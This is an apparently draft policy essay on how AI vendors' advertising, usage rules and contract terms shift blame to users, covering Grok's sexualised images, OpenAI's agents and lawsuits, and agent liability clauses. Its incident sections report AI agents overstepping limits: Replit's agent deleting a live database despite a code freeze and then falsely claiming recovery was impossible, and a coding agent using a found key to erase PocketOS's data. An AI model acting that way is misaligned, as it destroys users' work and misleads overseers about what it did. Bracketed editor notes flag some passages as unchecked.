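The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026). *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, that no system can be perfect, and that it wants policies for the whole industry. In August, the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with tighter safeguards and parental controls.

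OpenAI has a point about the industry, since nine state courts could reach nine different conclusions about one company while its competitors change nothing. Its new protections are a weaker defence because, although they may show that ChatGPT is safer now, the states are also complaining about what OpenAI said before it introduced them.

### Grok's image tools

[Note for the editor, to be removed before publication: none of the supplied pages covers Grok's image tools. The passages about them in this section rest on background knowledge that ends in early 2026. They need checking against sources, and any later decisions by regulators need adding.]

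In August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, a tool for making pictures and short videos, with a setting called "spicy" for racier results. xAI's usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. When a reporter for *The Verge* used the setting, it produced a topless video of Taylor Swift, although the reporter had not asked for nudity.

The larger scandal began in late December on Musk's social network X. Users could reply to someone's photograph and ask Grok to edit it, and many asked it to show women in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, often where the woman would see them.

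The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that it had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days. The campaign group did not determine how many of the images were edits of real photographs, so its total does not show how many victims there were.

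Musk said in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This is fair to users, because an adult who uses software to undress a stranger in a picture knows what he is doing and can easily refrain. But the woman in the picture never agreed to xAI's terms, and punishing one user at a time does little about a tool that can produce thousands of images an hour. A bikini picture may not count as pornographic, so some users may have humiliated people without breaking xAI's rule.

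### Invited uses and failed safeguards

A feature invites a use when the vendor built it to produce that result, such as nudity when someone selects "spicy". A safeguard fails when the product does something the vendor tried to prevent, as when ChatGPT gave a teenager information that its training should have made it withhold.

An injured person has to prove different things depending on whether the vendor invited the use or a safeguard failed. If the vendor invited the use, its purpose is visible on the screen, and the dispute is about whether it did enough to keep the feature from being used on people who hadn't consented. If a safeguard failed, the dispute is about how good the protection could have been, what the vendor knew about its weaknesses and how quickly the vendor responded.

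Real products often combine an advertised use with a missing or failed safeguard. xAI invited sexual images but banned those of real people, so its software had to tell them apart. The editing tool on X carried no "spicy" label, so the December images are more the result of a missing safeguard than of an advertised use. OpenAI invited people to confide in ChatGPT, and its protections failed when one user confided something dangerous.

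A failure also starts to look like a choice once the vendor knows about it and leaves the product running. On 9 January 2026, X restricted image requests so that only paying subscribers could make them to Grok on the network. The British government criticised this for turning the ability to make unlawful images into a premium service. Several days later, X announced that it would block all users, including subscribers, from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing.

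Regulators directed their first measures at the companies. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating whether X had protected people in the country from illegal content. On 26 January, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks before adding Grok's features to the network.

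## Agents: who answers for what the software does

An agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software, such as buying, sending or deleting, with little step-by-step direction. It can therefore do things that nobody specifically asked for, whereas Grok made a picture only when someone asked for one. An agent might order the wrong sofa or delete a client's files while its owner is asleep. Vendors' terms generally make the owner responsible for what the agent does, although vendors advertise agents as a way to stop supervising the work.

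### The clauses on actions

Microsoft holds users solely responsible for Copilot Actions, including "any results or consequences". Under Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), individual customers are responsible for everything Claude does on their instructions and acknowledge that its actions may not "operate as you intended". Anthropic also requires people who build or deploy agents to ensure that the agents' actions in browsers and connected systems comply with its usage policy.

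OpenAI wrote a separate section of its service terms for dots, the always-on agents it launched in ChatGPT on 29 September 2026. ConductAtlas dates the section to the following day. The section makes users responsible for what dots do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing what the dots do and send.

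These clauses leave some room for argument about an agent that exceeds its instructions. If a woman asks a dot to compare car prices and it pays a deposit on a car, she could say it wasn't acting on her behalf. Other companies have tried to rule that argument out, with varying success:

- Docker makes tools that programmers use to package and run software. Docker (2026) holds customers solely responsible for an agent's actions, "regardless of whether the action was anticipated, authorized in advance, or foreseeable".
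- JPMorgan Chase, the bank, holds customers responsible for agents that use its services for them, even if an agent "exceeds the authority you gave it". The quotation comes from PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'*, a review of companies' terms.
- Vercel, which hosts websites, has customers agree to be "legally bound" by what its AI does for them "in accordance with your settings", in the wording that ConductAtlas reproduces. The mention of settings might help a customer whose AI ignored them.

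Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, keeps more of the risk. By PromptArmor's reading, Splunk remains liable for defects in its AI features and for its own gross negligence, but customers must cover claims that arise because they failed to supervise an agent.

If a human assistant spends a client's money without permission, the client can refuse to honour some of the resulting contracts and can sue the assistant. Nobody can sue a software agent, so its user has to seek compensation from the vendor, whose terms usually cap the amount. Anthropic's consumer cap is the greater of six months' fees and $100, or $120 for someone who pays $20 a month.

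Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) examines whether a purchase binds the user when a buying agent oversteps its authority. It points to the rules on errors in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most American states have adopted. Those rules suit a shopper who types the wrong quantity into a store's website better than one whose own agent enters the wrong quantity.

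A customer whose agent buys the wrong thing may also find that each company refers her to another. OpenAI tells users to raise payment errors with their bank or payment provider, but Chase's terms make the customer responsible for her agent's mistakes. Microsoft sends people who shop through Copilot to the merchant, but Target, for one, treats what an agent does for a customer as the customer's own act, according to SlashGear. Consumer law may protect her from an unauthorised payment, whatever the bank's terms, but it is unclear whether a payment is unauthorised if she gave the agent her card.

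Vendors have sensible reasons for making the user responsible by default. The user decides which accounts an agent can reach and is often the only person who knows whether a purchase was wanted. A vendor that paid for every unwanted order would also have to pay people who had changed their minds. Docker's business customers choose which files and network addresses an agent may use, and Docker can't know which of those files matter. These reasons are much weaker when the agent does something the user has forbidden.

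### Rules on high-stakes actions

OpenAI bars customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". These areas include law, medicine, housing, insurance and "financial activities and credit". In November 2025 OpenAI applied the rule only to high-stakes "decisions". Since 20 November 2026 the rule has also covered transactions and submissions that materially affect someone's rights or other important interests.

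This change matters for agents. Someone who chooses a flat to rent herself, but lets her agent fill in and submit the application without her checking it, may now be breaking OpenAI's rule.

Anthropic's version would probably allow this, because its housing rule covers the people who approve or rank applications and exempts carrying out a decision that a person has already made. The policy is stricter about tax returns. If Claude prepares one for someone to sign, a person with relevant training must review it first. This requirement applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products this way, which could include someone doing their own taxes, though Anthropic may have had accountants and tax services in mind.

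### The advertising

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, it promised "complex tasks from start to finish" in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) and suggested having the agent plan and buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. In *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI told users not to automate stock trading, and not to automate decisions about matters such as credit and employment without human involvement. The two documents are consistent because these restrictions don't cover buying breakfast ingredients.

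By 2026 OpenAI was advertising agents that could work unattended for longer. ChatGPT Work, launched in July, was supposed to handle complex tasks for hours by splitting them into steps and "completing them independently", as Android Authority reported. It could also repeat a task on a schedule or start one in response to an event, such as an email arriving. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Work, an agent built to finish the job* noted that OpenAI emphasised that the user decides when the agent needs approval. On 22 July OpenAI (2026) introduced Presence, a "battle-tested" product for companies whose agents resolve customers' problems and take approved actions in company systems.

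OpenAI went further when it launched dots, which *Introducing dots* described as "built to handle everything". Sam Altman told the audience at the company's developer conference that they could delegate ambitious work to dots as they would to "a high agency engineer or a chief of staff", according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, and a boss mostly doesn't check a chief of staff's work.

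On 2 December OpenAI made dots available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a dot that detects a rise in the internet bill and looks for a better deal, watches for apartments that fit a budget, and finds that a television the user bought is now $300 cheaper. The dot then starts a refund request "once you approve".

OpenAI seems to have chosen these examples carefully, and none of them clearly breaks the rule on high-stakes actions. The dot looks for an apartment but doesn't apply for one, and it waits for approval before asking for the refund. The slogan is harder to reconcile with the rule, because "everything" includes applying for the apartment.

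A similar boundary applies to the uses Anthropic advertises to small businesses. The company promotes Claude for payroll planning, and its usage policy exempts business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual. A shop owner who lets Claude plan next month's wage bill is probably within the policy. If Claude also cuts one employee's hours that same afternoon, a qualified person has to review the change, and the employee has to be told that AI was involved.

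### Whether users can supervise an agent

OpenAI gives owners several ways to supervise their dots. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that each dot works on its own cloud computer, which its owner can open at any time. A dot without a task can look through connected apps for ways to help, but it can't change anything in them. A separate check called auto-review runs before actions that could affect accounts or share information, and a monitoring system can stop a dot. Owners can also set their own rules for what a dot may do.

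Some of an agent's work is easy to supervise. One early tester had forgotten to bill a publication, and his dot prepared the invoice and waited for his approval. He could check the amount and recipient in a few seconds. But dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps and work on several projects at once. Reviewing a day of that work could take much of another day, while OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) promotes dots as giving people "more time and attention" for other things.

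Another problem is that many people use an agent to write software because they can't program. They can check whether a button works, but not whether the code behind it exposes customers' passwords.

Mark Khater of the University of Cambridge argues that vendors' disclaimers are based on the idea that software is a tool whose operator controls the output. "Agentic AI breaks that logic entirely", he told Barry in *AI Terms of Service Hope You Don't Read the Fine Print*. That is a slight overstatement, because the owner still decides whether the agent can access the bank account at all. But the owner mostly controls access, and the vendors' clauses also cover each action the agent then takes. Jason Barnwell, chief legal officer of the contract-software company Agiloft, expects many vendors of agents to keep shifting most of the risk to customers "for a time".

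#### How often people approve

[Note for the editor, to be removed before publication: none of the supplied pages covers Anthropic's approval figures, the Replit and PocketOS deletions, or Amazon's suit against Perplexity. Those passages rest on background knowledge that ends in spring 2026. They need checking against sources, and any later rulings need adding.]

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, normally asks for permission before it edits files or runs most commands. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these requests. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Judging by research on people who monitor automated systems, though, users who approve so many requests are unlikely to read each one closely.

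Many users turn the requests off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed Claude Code sessions and found that new users let the tool run without asking for approval in about 20% of them. Among people who had used it for around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic says this is because they had stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. That is plausible, and watching for trouble may be a better way to supervise. But the data cover only settings and interruptions, so they don't show whether anyone was looking at the screen. Claude Code's users are also mostly programmers, who are better able to notice a mistake than someone whose agent handles her insurance.

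Anthropic responded with "auto mode", in which a second model checks actions and blocks the ones that look dangerous. In the company's tests, the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic recommended auto mode as safer than no checks, but not as a substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

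This is a reasonable trade-off for an ordinary programming task. It is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's consumer terms of October 2025, which told users not to rely on any action "without independently confirming" its accuracy. The company now has its own evidence that many users don't review actions one by one, and it has built a feature for people who prefer not to review them that way.

### The Replit database

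Replit sells a service in which customers describe a program in ordinary language and an agent writes and runs it. People call this "vibe coding", and Replit advertised itself as the safest place to do it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent about twelve days building an application on Replit and posted about it on X. Most of what follows is his account.

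The application used a database with records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his explicit permission. Around the ninth day, it ran a command that erased the live database. When he asked what had happened, it replied that it had "panicked" when it saw empty results and had violated his instructions. It also told him the data could not be recovered. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked.

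The agent's explanation is poor evidence of the cause. A language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer. This agent's account described the loss as months of work, though the project was less than two weeks old. The false statement about the rollback mattered more, because a more trusting user would have given up on the data.

Lemkin's instruction was very clear, but it existed only as text in a conversation, and Replit offered no setting to enforce it. The agent could also write directly to the live data, because Replit did not yet automatically separate the development database from the live one. Professional programmers usually keep the two apart, but Replit was selling to people who might not know that there should be two.

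Lemkin could have limited the damage by keeping his own copy of the data, but that wouldn't have stopped the agent from breaking the freeze. Under a clause like Docker's, the deletion would count as his own act even though he had expressly forbidden it.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, instead called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it should never have been possible. Replit offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. It also began to separate development and live databases automatically, and started work on a mode in which customers could plan changes with the agent without letting it make any. Only Replit could have made these changes, and they would have prevented the deletion much more reliably than further warnings from Lemkin.

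### A deletion involving four companies

Responsibility was harder to assign in April 2026, when Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which sells software to car-rental businesses, reported that an agent had deleted his company's live data. Crane was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He said the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. The backups were in the same volume. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

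Crane blamed Cursor, which had advertised protection against destructive commands, and Railway, which had accepted the deletion without asking for confirmation. He had created the key to manage web addresses and said he hadn't known that it could also erase data. Critics replied that PocketOS had left a powerful key where an agent could read it and had no recent backup elsewhere. Both sides had a point. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions, which protects other customers who make the same mistake.

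In 2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside organisations' systems during tests, when there was no customer to blame.

### Shopping agents and Amazon's suit against Perplexity

An agent that follows its user's instructions exactly may still be unwelcome on the shopping site it uses. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity in federal court in California under federal and state laws against unauthorised access to computers. Amazon alleged that Comet disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that Perplexity evaded a technical block within a day of its introduction.

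Perplexity called the suit bullying. It argued that an agent working for a customer has the same permissions as the customer and doesn't need to identify itself. It also accused Amazon of wanting shoppers to see more advertisements, which an agent ignores. Amazon replied that other companies that buy for people, such as food-delivery services, identify themselves to the businesses they buy from. Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions, and Amazon has shopping agents of its own.

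In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. She found that Amazon would probably succeed because Perplexity had permission from customers, but not from Amazon, to enter the customers' accounts. An appeals court paused the order later that month. Neither ruling decided the case.

If Judge Chesney's reasoning holds, customers can't authorise an agent to enter their accounts when the shop objects. Amazon sued Comet's vendor, which makes sense because customers don't control how the browser identifies itself. But a shop can also close the account of a customer who breaks its terms, and that customer may have known only that the browser could shop for them.

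The customer may be breaking the vendor's rules as well. Anthropic forbids using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". Someone who sends a Claude-based agent past a shop's block could therefore breach both the shop's terms and Anthropic's.

Chase allows AI agents only if they label their traffic and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. PromptArmor objects that no language model can do this every time. The customer is responsible if the agent breaks these rules, even though she didn't build the agent and can't test it.

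*Building Responsible AI Agents*, from the law firm Fenwick, warns developers that if an agent can't make a binding contract for its user, the user may not be bound by the shop's terms, which creates a problem for the company that built the agent. It advises developers to show users what they are agreeing to and keep a record of their consent.

OpenAI tells users, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the application behind it and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy. Someone who connects a dot to ten apps would have to review ten sets of terms and ten privacy policies. A vendor could instead check a popular shop's rules once on behalf of all its customers.

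## How the contradictions move blame to users

Someone who connects an agent to ten apps has probably agreed to more rules than she can follow. If the agent causes a loss, she may well have broken one of them. People who confide in a chatbot, or ask it about an illness or a lawsuit, are often in a similar position.

The table sorts the main cases by the gap between what the vendor offered and what its documents said. The entries on Scott Winters, Graciela Dela Torre and Adam Raine rest partly on allegations in pending lawsuits.

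| Gap | Case | Use invited | Rule or disclaimer | Who bore the loss | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised but forbidden | Grok's image tools | Sexualised pictures, through a "spicy" setting | No pornographic depictions of real people | The people in the pictures | Musk blamed users; X later blocked such edits |
| Advertised but disclaimed | Consumer Copilot | Help with informed decisions | "For entertainment purposes only" | No particular loss came to light | Microsoft called the wording outdated and promised to change it |
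| Advertised but disclaimed | Scott Winters | Health questions, though the main promotion came after his illness | No substitute for medical care | Winters | OpenAI said ChatGPT is not a doctor |
| Advertised but disclaimed | PocketOS | Programming with protection against destructive commands | Cursor's users cover some claims against it | PocketOS, until its host recovered the data | The host, Railway, began to delay deletions |
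| Built in but restricted | Graciela Dela Torre | General drafting; the model wrote court papers when asked | Tailored legal advice needs a professional's involvement | Her former insurer, Nippon Life | OpenAI pointed to people who misuse ChatGPT |
| Built in but restricted, with duties the user could hardly carry out | Adam Raine | Friendly conversation and homework help | No use for self-harm; a parent's permission for teenagers | Adam and his family | OpenAI cited misuse and denied causing his death; it also added parental controls |
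| A duty the user could hardly carry out | Jason Lemkin and Replit | Building software without programming skills | Users cover Replit's losses from their use | Lemkin, until he recovered the data | Replit accepted fault, offered a refund and changed the product |

Grok is the closest example of a vendor banning a use it advertises, though xAI had invited sexual images in general and banned only some of them. Disclaimers seem to be more common than bans on advertised uses, which makes commercial sense because a disclaimer protects the vendor without turning customers away.

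A vendor can also narrow a rule but keep its disclaimer. Winters's lawyers read OpenAI's October 2025 clause on licensed advice as covering people who ask for themselves, but OpenAI now aims the clause at those who build or offer tools for others. A user who asks about her own knee therefore no longer risks breaking the rule, but OpenAI still doesn't promise that the answer is right.

The contract protects the vendor least when the injured person never agreed to it. No clause can make Nippon Life or the women in Grok's pictures accept their losses. They had already suffered those losses when OpenAI and Musk responded by blaming the user. Musk's response was reasonable, if incomplete, because Grok's users meant to do what they did. OpenAI's response is less useful to Nippon Life because Dela Torre, the user in that case, probably can't pay.

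Replit behaved best, although it was also a cheap case in which to be generous, since Lemkin got his data back.

### From the advertisement to the blame

The cases suggest that blame reaches users in four steps:

1. Advertising leads people to expect that the product suits a task.
2. A policy or disclaimer treats that task as misuse, or as something people do at their own risk.
3. The contract leaves the cost with the user, or passes the vendor's own costs on to them.
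4. The vendor seldom enforces the rule, so the user first hears of it after something has gone wrong.

The effect of advertising is mostly inferred. Winters's lawyers do not identify an advertisement that he relied on, and it is unclear where Dela Torre got the idea that ChatGPT was designed for people without lawyers. PocketOS's founder comes closest to showing the effect, since he complained that Cursor had advertised a protection that failed. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) argues that marketing can suppress the scepticism that a disclaimer is supposed to raise, but cites no experiment that tests this. Still, companies presumably advertise because doing so changes what people expect.

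The reclassification of use as misuse is easier to document, because OpenAI has done it in court. It described Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT as misuse, and told the judge in the insurer's case to look to the people who misuse the product. It made both arguments after the harm, about conversations in which the model had taken part. Disclaimers shift blame less openly. In the terms for its models, as quoted by TechSpot, xAI warns that the output may be "not suitable for your intended purpose", which covers any use.

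On paper, the contracts move costs to users. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares the terms of several programming tools. Replit requires users to cover "any loss or damage incurred by Replit as a result of your use", though Lemkin may have accepted an earlier version of its terms. JetBrains asks users to cover claims about their inputs and outputs. Even OpenAI's promise to protect business customers against some claims lapses if those customers "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant safety features.

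But no vendor in the table is publicly known to have made a user pay under an indemnity. Those who suffered the losses mostly bore them, and disclaimers and liability caps help keep it that way. An indemnity may matter more as a threat or as a bargaining point for the vendor in settlement talks.

The best evidence of uneven enforcement comes from the Raines, who allege that OpenAI's software flagged many of Adam's messages but never stopped a conversation. For most other products, uneven enforcement is a guess, because vendors disclose so little about how they enforce their rules. Some rules are so broad that nobody could enforce them consistently. Microsoft tells Copilot users not to create "violence or gore", which, read literally, rules out help with a murder mystery. It also reserves the right to end anyone's access without notice. When many customers break a rule harmlessly, the vendor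 can choose which of them to enforce it against.

The contradictions can move blame to users even if nobody planned it. Lawyers write for the worst case, marketing staff write to sell, and safety staff may have good reasons not to punish a user in distress. The company still ends up with a rule it can cite against an injured customer.

### Whether people read the terms

Hardly anyone reads the terms they agree to. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two of every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it. The study predates ChatGPT, but there is little reason to think people read its terms more carefully.

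Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a made-up social network. Its terms of service would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read properly, but people spent an average of 51 seconds on them. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy. Public Citizen's *Study finds 83% of consumers agreed to social network terms of service* describes a follow-up with 500 people aged 50 and over, most of whom accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or an eyeball.

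Skipping the terms is a sensible use of time for someone who can't negotiate them. Users would also have to reread them, because vendors keep changing them. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) notes that updates probably go unread too, and that privacy policies have become longer and harder to read over the past 20 years. Few consumer customers are likely to have noticed when Microsoft (2026) changed the organisation that handles their arbitration and added a round of mediation for groups of related claims in September 2026.

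Occasionally one reader informs everyone else, as happened with Copilot's entertainment clause, though not always accurately.

### Whether warnings change what people do

Users are more likely to see a warning if it appears next to the answer. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested such a warning on 186 medical students. Each student read three ambiguous cases and chose between two diagnoses, then saw advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other one. Students who also saw a prominent warning changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

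That paper's title is a little too strong. The students mostly ignored ChatGPT's advice with or without the warning, so the warning had little reliance to reduce. The margin of error was also wide enough to hide a moderate effect, and patients may react differently from people with some medical training.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, got a more encouraging result. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from the American law-school entrance test and count the contents of jars in two photographs. The participants answered, saw advice from GPT-4o that was often wrong, and answered again. For some of them, the advice ended with a reminder to verify it and adapt it to their own problem. The reminder made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice on the logic questions, but not on the jars.

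This may be because a person can reread a logic question and check the argument, but can't count beans hidden behind other beans. If so, a warning helps people who can check the answer, but does little for a patient who can't judge a diagnosis. Bo and colleagues also doubt the effect would last once people got used to the reminder.

*The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a high-school student's survey of 52 people, found that the position of a disclaimer made no significant difference to how much people said it influenced them. Some respondents took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trusted the text more. The survey is weak evidence for this effect, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, nearly as high as those who saw one in bold type.

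Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of people using AI for practical tasks and concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. Links to sources did better, probably because they make checking easier. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail also did better. Explanations could backfire by making people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

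Experience can teach people to distrust an unreliable AI even when a warning doesn't, if they find out when the AI was wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants discuss five reasoning questions with a chatbot instructed to argue either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the always-right chatbot 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong chatbot still persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the always-right one.

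Those numbers don't predict how often people fall for an ordinary product's mistakes, because the questions were deliberately tricky and no vendor sells a chatbot that is always wrong. Feedback probably matters for ordinary products too. A patient may not learn for weeks that a diagnosis was wrong, and a person who signs a bad contract may not find out for years. Feedback also isn't always enough. Dela Torre kept filing motions after the judge had rejected her first.

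### Supervising a system that usually works

Users have more to do under clauses on agents than under warnings, because they are expected to keep watching the agent. Training doesn't necessarily make people good at this. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o. For one of the two groups, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions. About 70% of the physicians consulted the suggestions, and those who received the flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

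Those physicians only had to notice errors in six cases, whereas pilots supervise automation for hours at a time. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) draws on decades of research about pilots. As automation increases, they generally become less aware of what the aircraft is doing, and their skill at flying by hand declines with disuse. People are also bad at taking over suddenly in an emergency. These findings make the high approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests less surprising.

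#### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the person closest to the system similarly protects the technology's reputation.

One of her examples is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Misleading information in the control room led the operators to think there was too much water, so they shut off the backup pumps. Early headlines blamed human error. The operators had made the accident worse, but the plant's managers had ignored persistent trouble with the filters, and designers had left out a gauge that the operators needed.

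In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot handed control to the crew. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their careers in highly automated Airbuses. They responded wrongly to a stall, and the plane crashed less than five minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but had not yet done so on that plane.

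Aviation has a similar gap between advertising and small print. When Airbus introduced an earlier model, an expert told a reporter that its computers would protect the plane from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Yet American regulations make the pilot directly responsible for the flight. Under the certification rules Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can be said to have failed.

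OpenAI's requirement that owners give dots appropriate oversight could also move blame to users. Whenever a dot does something wrong, OpenAI can argue that the owner should have supervised it more closely.

Elish doesn't claim that every accident ends this way. In the 1980s, a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation machine, to give several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technician couldn't have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and the story became public only after months of investigation.

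Elish's idea fits the AI cases only in part. She writes about public blame rather than legal liability, and much of the public has blamed the vendors. OpenAI drew anger for using the word "misuse", and Replit accepted fault within days. Attempts to blame the user appear mostly in contracts and court papers. Famous cases may give the wrong impression, though, because people who blame themselves for a mistake are unlikely to sue or post about it. Elish similarly warns that people who think they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

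Amazon is a closer match. TechSpot reports that its cloud business had at least two outages after engineers let an AI coding tool make changes without enough oversight, and that Amazon blamed user error. Amazon may be right, since supervising the tool was presumably part of the engineers' job, but Amazon also decided how much time they had to do it.

### The critics' argument

The critics want responsibility to rest with the companies. In *OpenAI Tries to Shift Responsibility to Users*, Muldowney and Bender (2025) discuss the October 2025 clause on licensed advice. They argue that vendors design chatbots to imitate how doctors and lawyers write, while people in the industry predict that AI will soon replace both professions. In their view, OpenAI wants to "have it both ways" by making money from people who ask medical and legal questions while using its policy to avoid liability for the answers.

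Karan Singhal of OpenAI had already tried to reassure users who feared losing a useful service, saying that neither the rule nor the model's behaviour had changed. His reply rather supports the critics, since it means the rule and the behaviour had conflicted for some time.

Muldowney and Bender are also right that people find chatbots persuasive. In the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted chatbot advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

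They go too far in concluding that nobody should use a chatbot for medical or legal advice. They call the output "random", which is hard to reconcile with the results from the Nairobi clinics, and their advice would leave people who can't afford a lawyer with less help. Their argument is also strong for a sick man who believes a confident diagnosis but weak for someone who uses Grok to undress a stranger. A lawyer who files invented cases falls somewhere in between, probably closer to the Grok user, because checking the cases is the lawyer's job.

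### The vendors' case

One argument vendors make for leaving much of the risk with users is that nobody can certify a general-purpose tool for every use. This is a good reason for Microsoft not to guarantee every answer Copilot gives. It is a weaker reason when a vendor advertises a specific use, because the vendor can test that use. Outside researchers tested ChatGPT Health's advice on urgent care with far less money than OpenAI has.

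Users also know things that the vendor doesn't. Nobody at Cursor or Anthropic could have known that PocketOS had left a powerful access key in an unrelated file. But in several other cases, the user had told the product the important fact. Winters says he told ChatGPT that he couldn't walk, Dela Torre uploaded her lawyer's letter, and Lemkin had ordered a code freeze. Sometimes users leave out a fact because they don't realize it matters, as patients do when they fail to mention a symptom.

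The argument about careless businesses is stronger. A vendor can't inspect every clinic or recruiter that builds on its model, and a usage policy gives it grounds to cut off a recruiter that lets the model reject job applicants unsupervised. A business also has the resources to read the policy. This justifies rules for deployers, but it does little to justify applying the same rules to a woman with a sore knee. OpenAI's current clause on licensed advice draws that distinction. Relying on vendors to police such businesses also has limits, since it took the FTC to stop DoNotPay's claims about its "robot lawyer".

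The argument with the most at stake is that heavier liability would make vendors refuse more questions, leaving people without help. Blanket refusals could have done this to both Winters and Adam Raine. A vendor facing a large verdict would notice harm from a bad answer much more than harm from a refusal, because people who get no answer rarely sue.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would protect developers from tort claims (injury claims that don't depend on a contract) when a user's misuse causes the harm. It presents this protection as an incentive for companies to join a private system of oversight, and would leave consumer-protection law in force. The protection would probably not stop the states that are suing OpenAI over its public statements, at least where they rely on consumer statutes. Its effect on the Raines' claim would depend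 on what defines misuse. If the vendor's own usage policy defined it, the policy's ban on self-harm might be enough to defeat the claim.

So far, lawsuits haven't made OpenAI retreat. It launched ChatGPT Health about five months after the Raines sued, and it has responded to cases about teenagers mainly by adding safeguards. But no court has yet ordered it to pay a large sum in any of the cases in the table, and such a verdict might make it more cautious.

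## What courts and statutes do when advertising and small print disagree

Courts have long dealt with sellers who promise one thing in public and another in the contract, though a large verdict over a chatbot's advice would be new. Small print generally protects a seller fairly well against a customer who has only lost money. It protects the seller much less against someone who was physically injured, and very little against a regulator.

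### Promises that a disclaimer can't cancel

Nearly every American state has adopted the sales rules of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law. Under section 2-313, a seller who states a fact or makes a promise about goods gives the buyer an express warranty if the statement is part of the basis of the bargain. The seller doesn't have to use the word "warranty", and the statement can appear in an advertisement. General praise doesn't create a warranty. "Taxes done right" is probably praise, while "finds every deduction you qualify for" is a promise a buyer can test.

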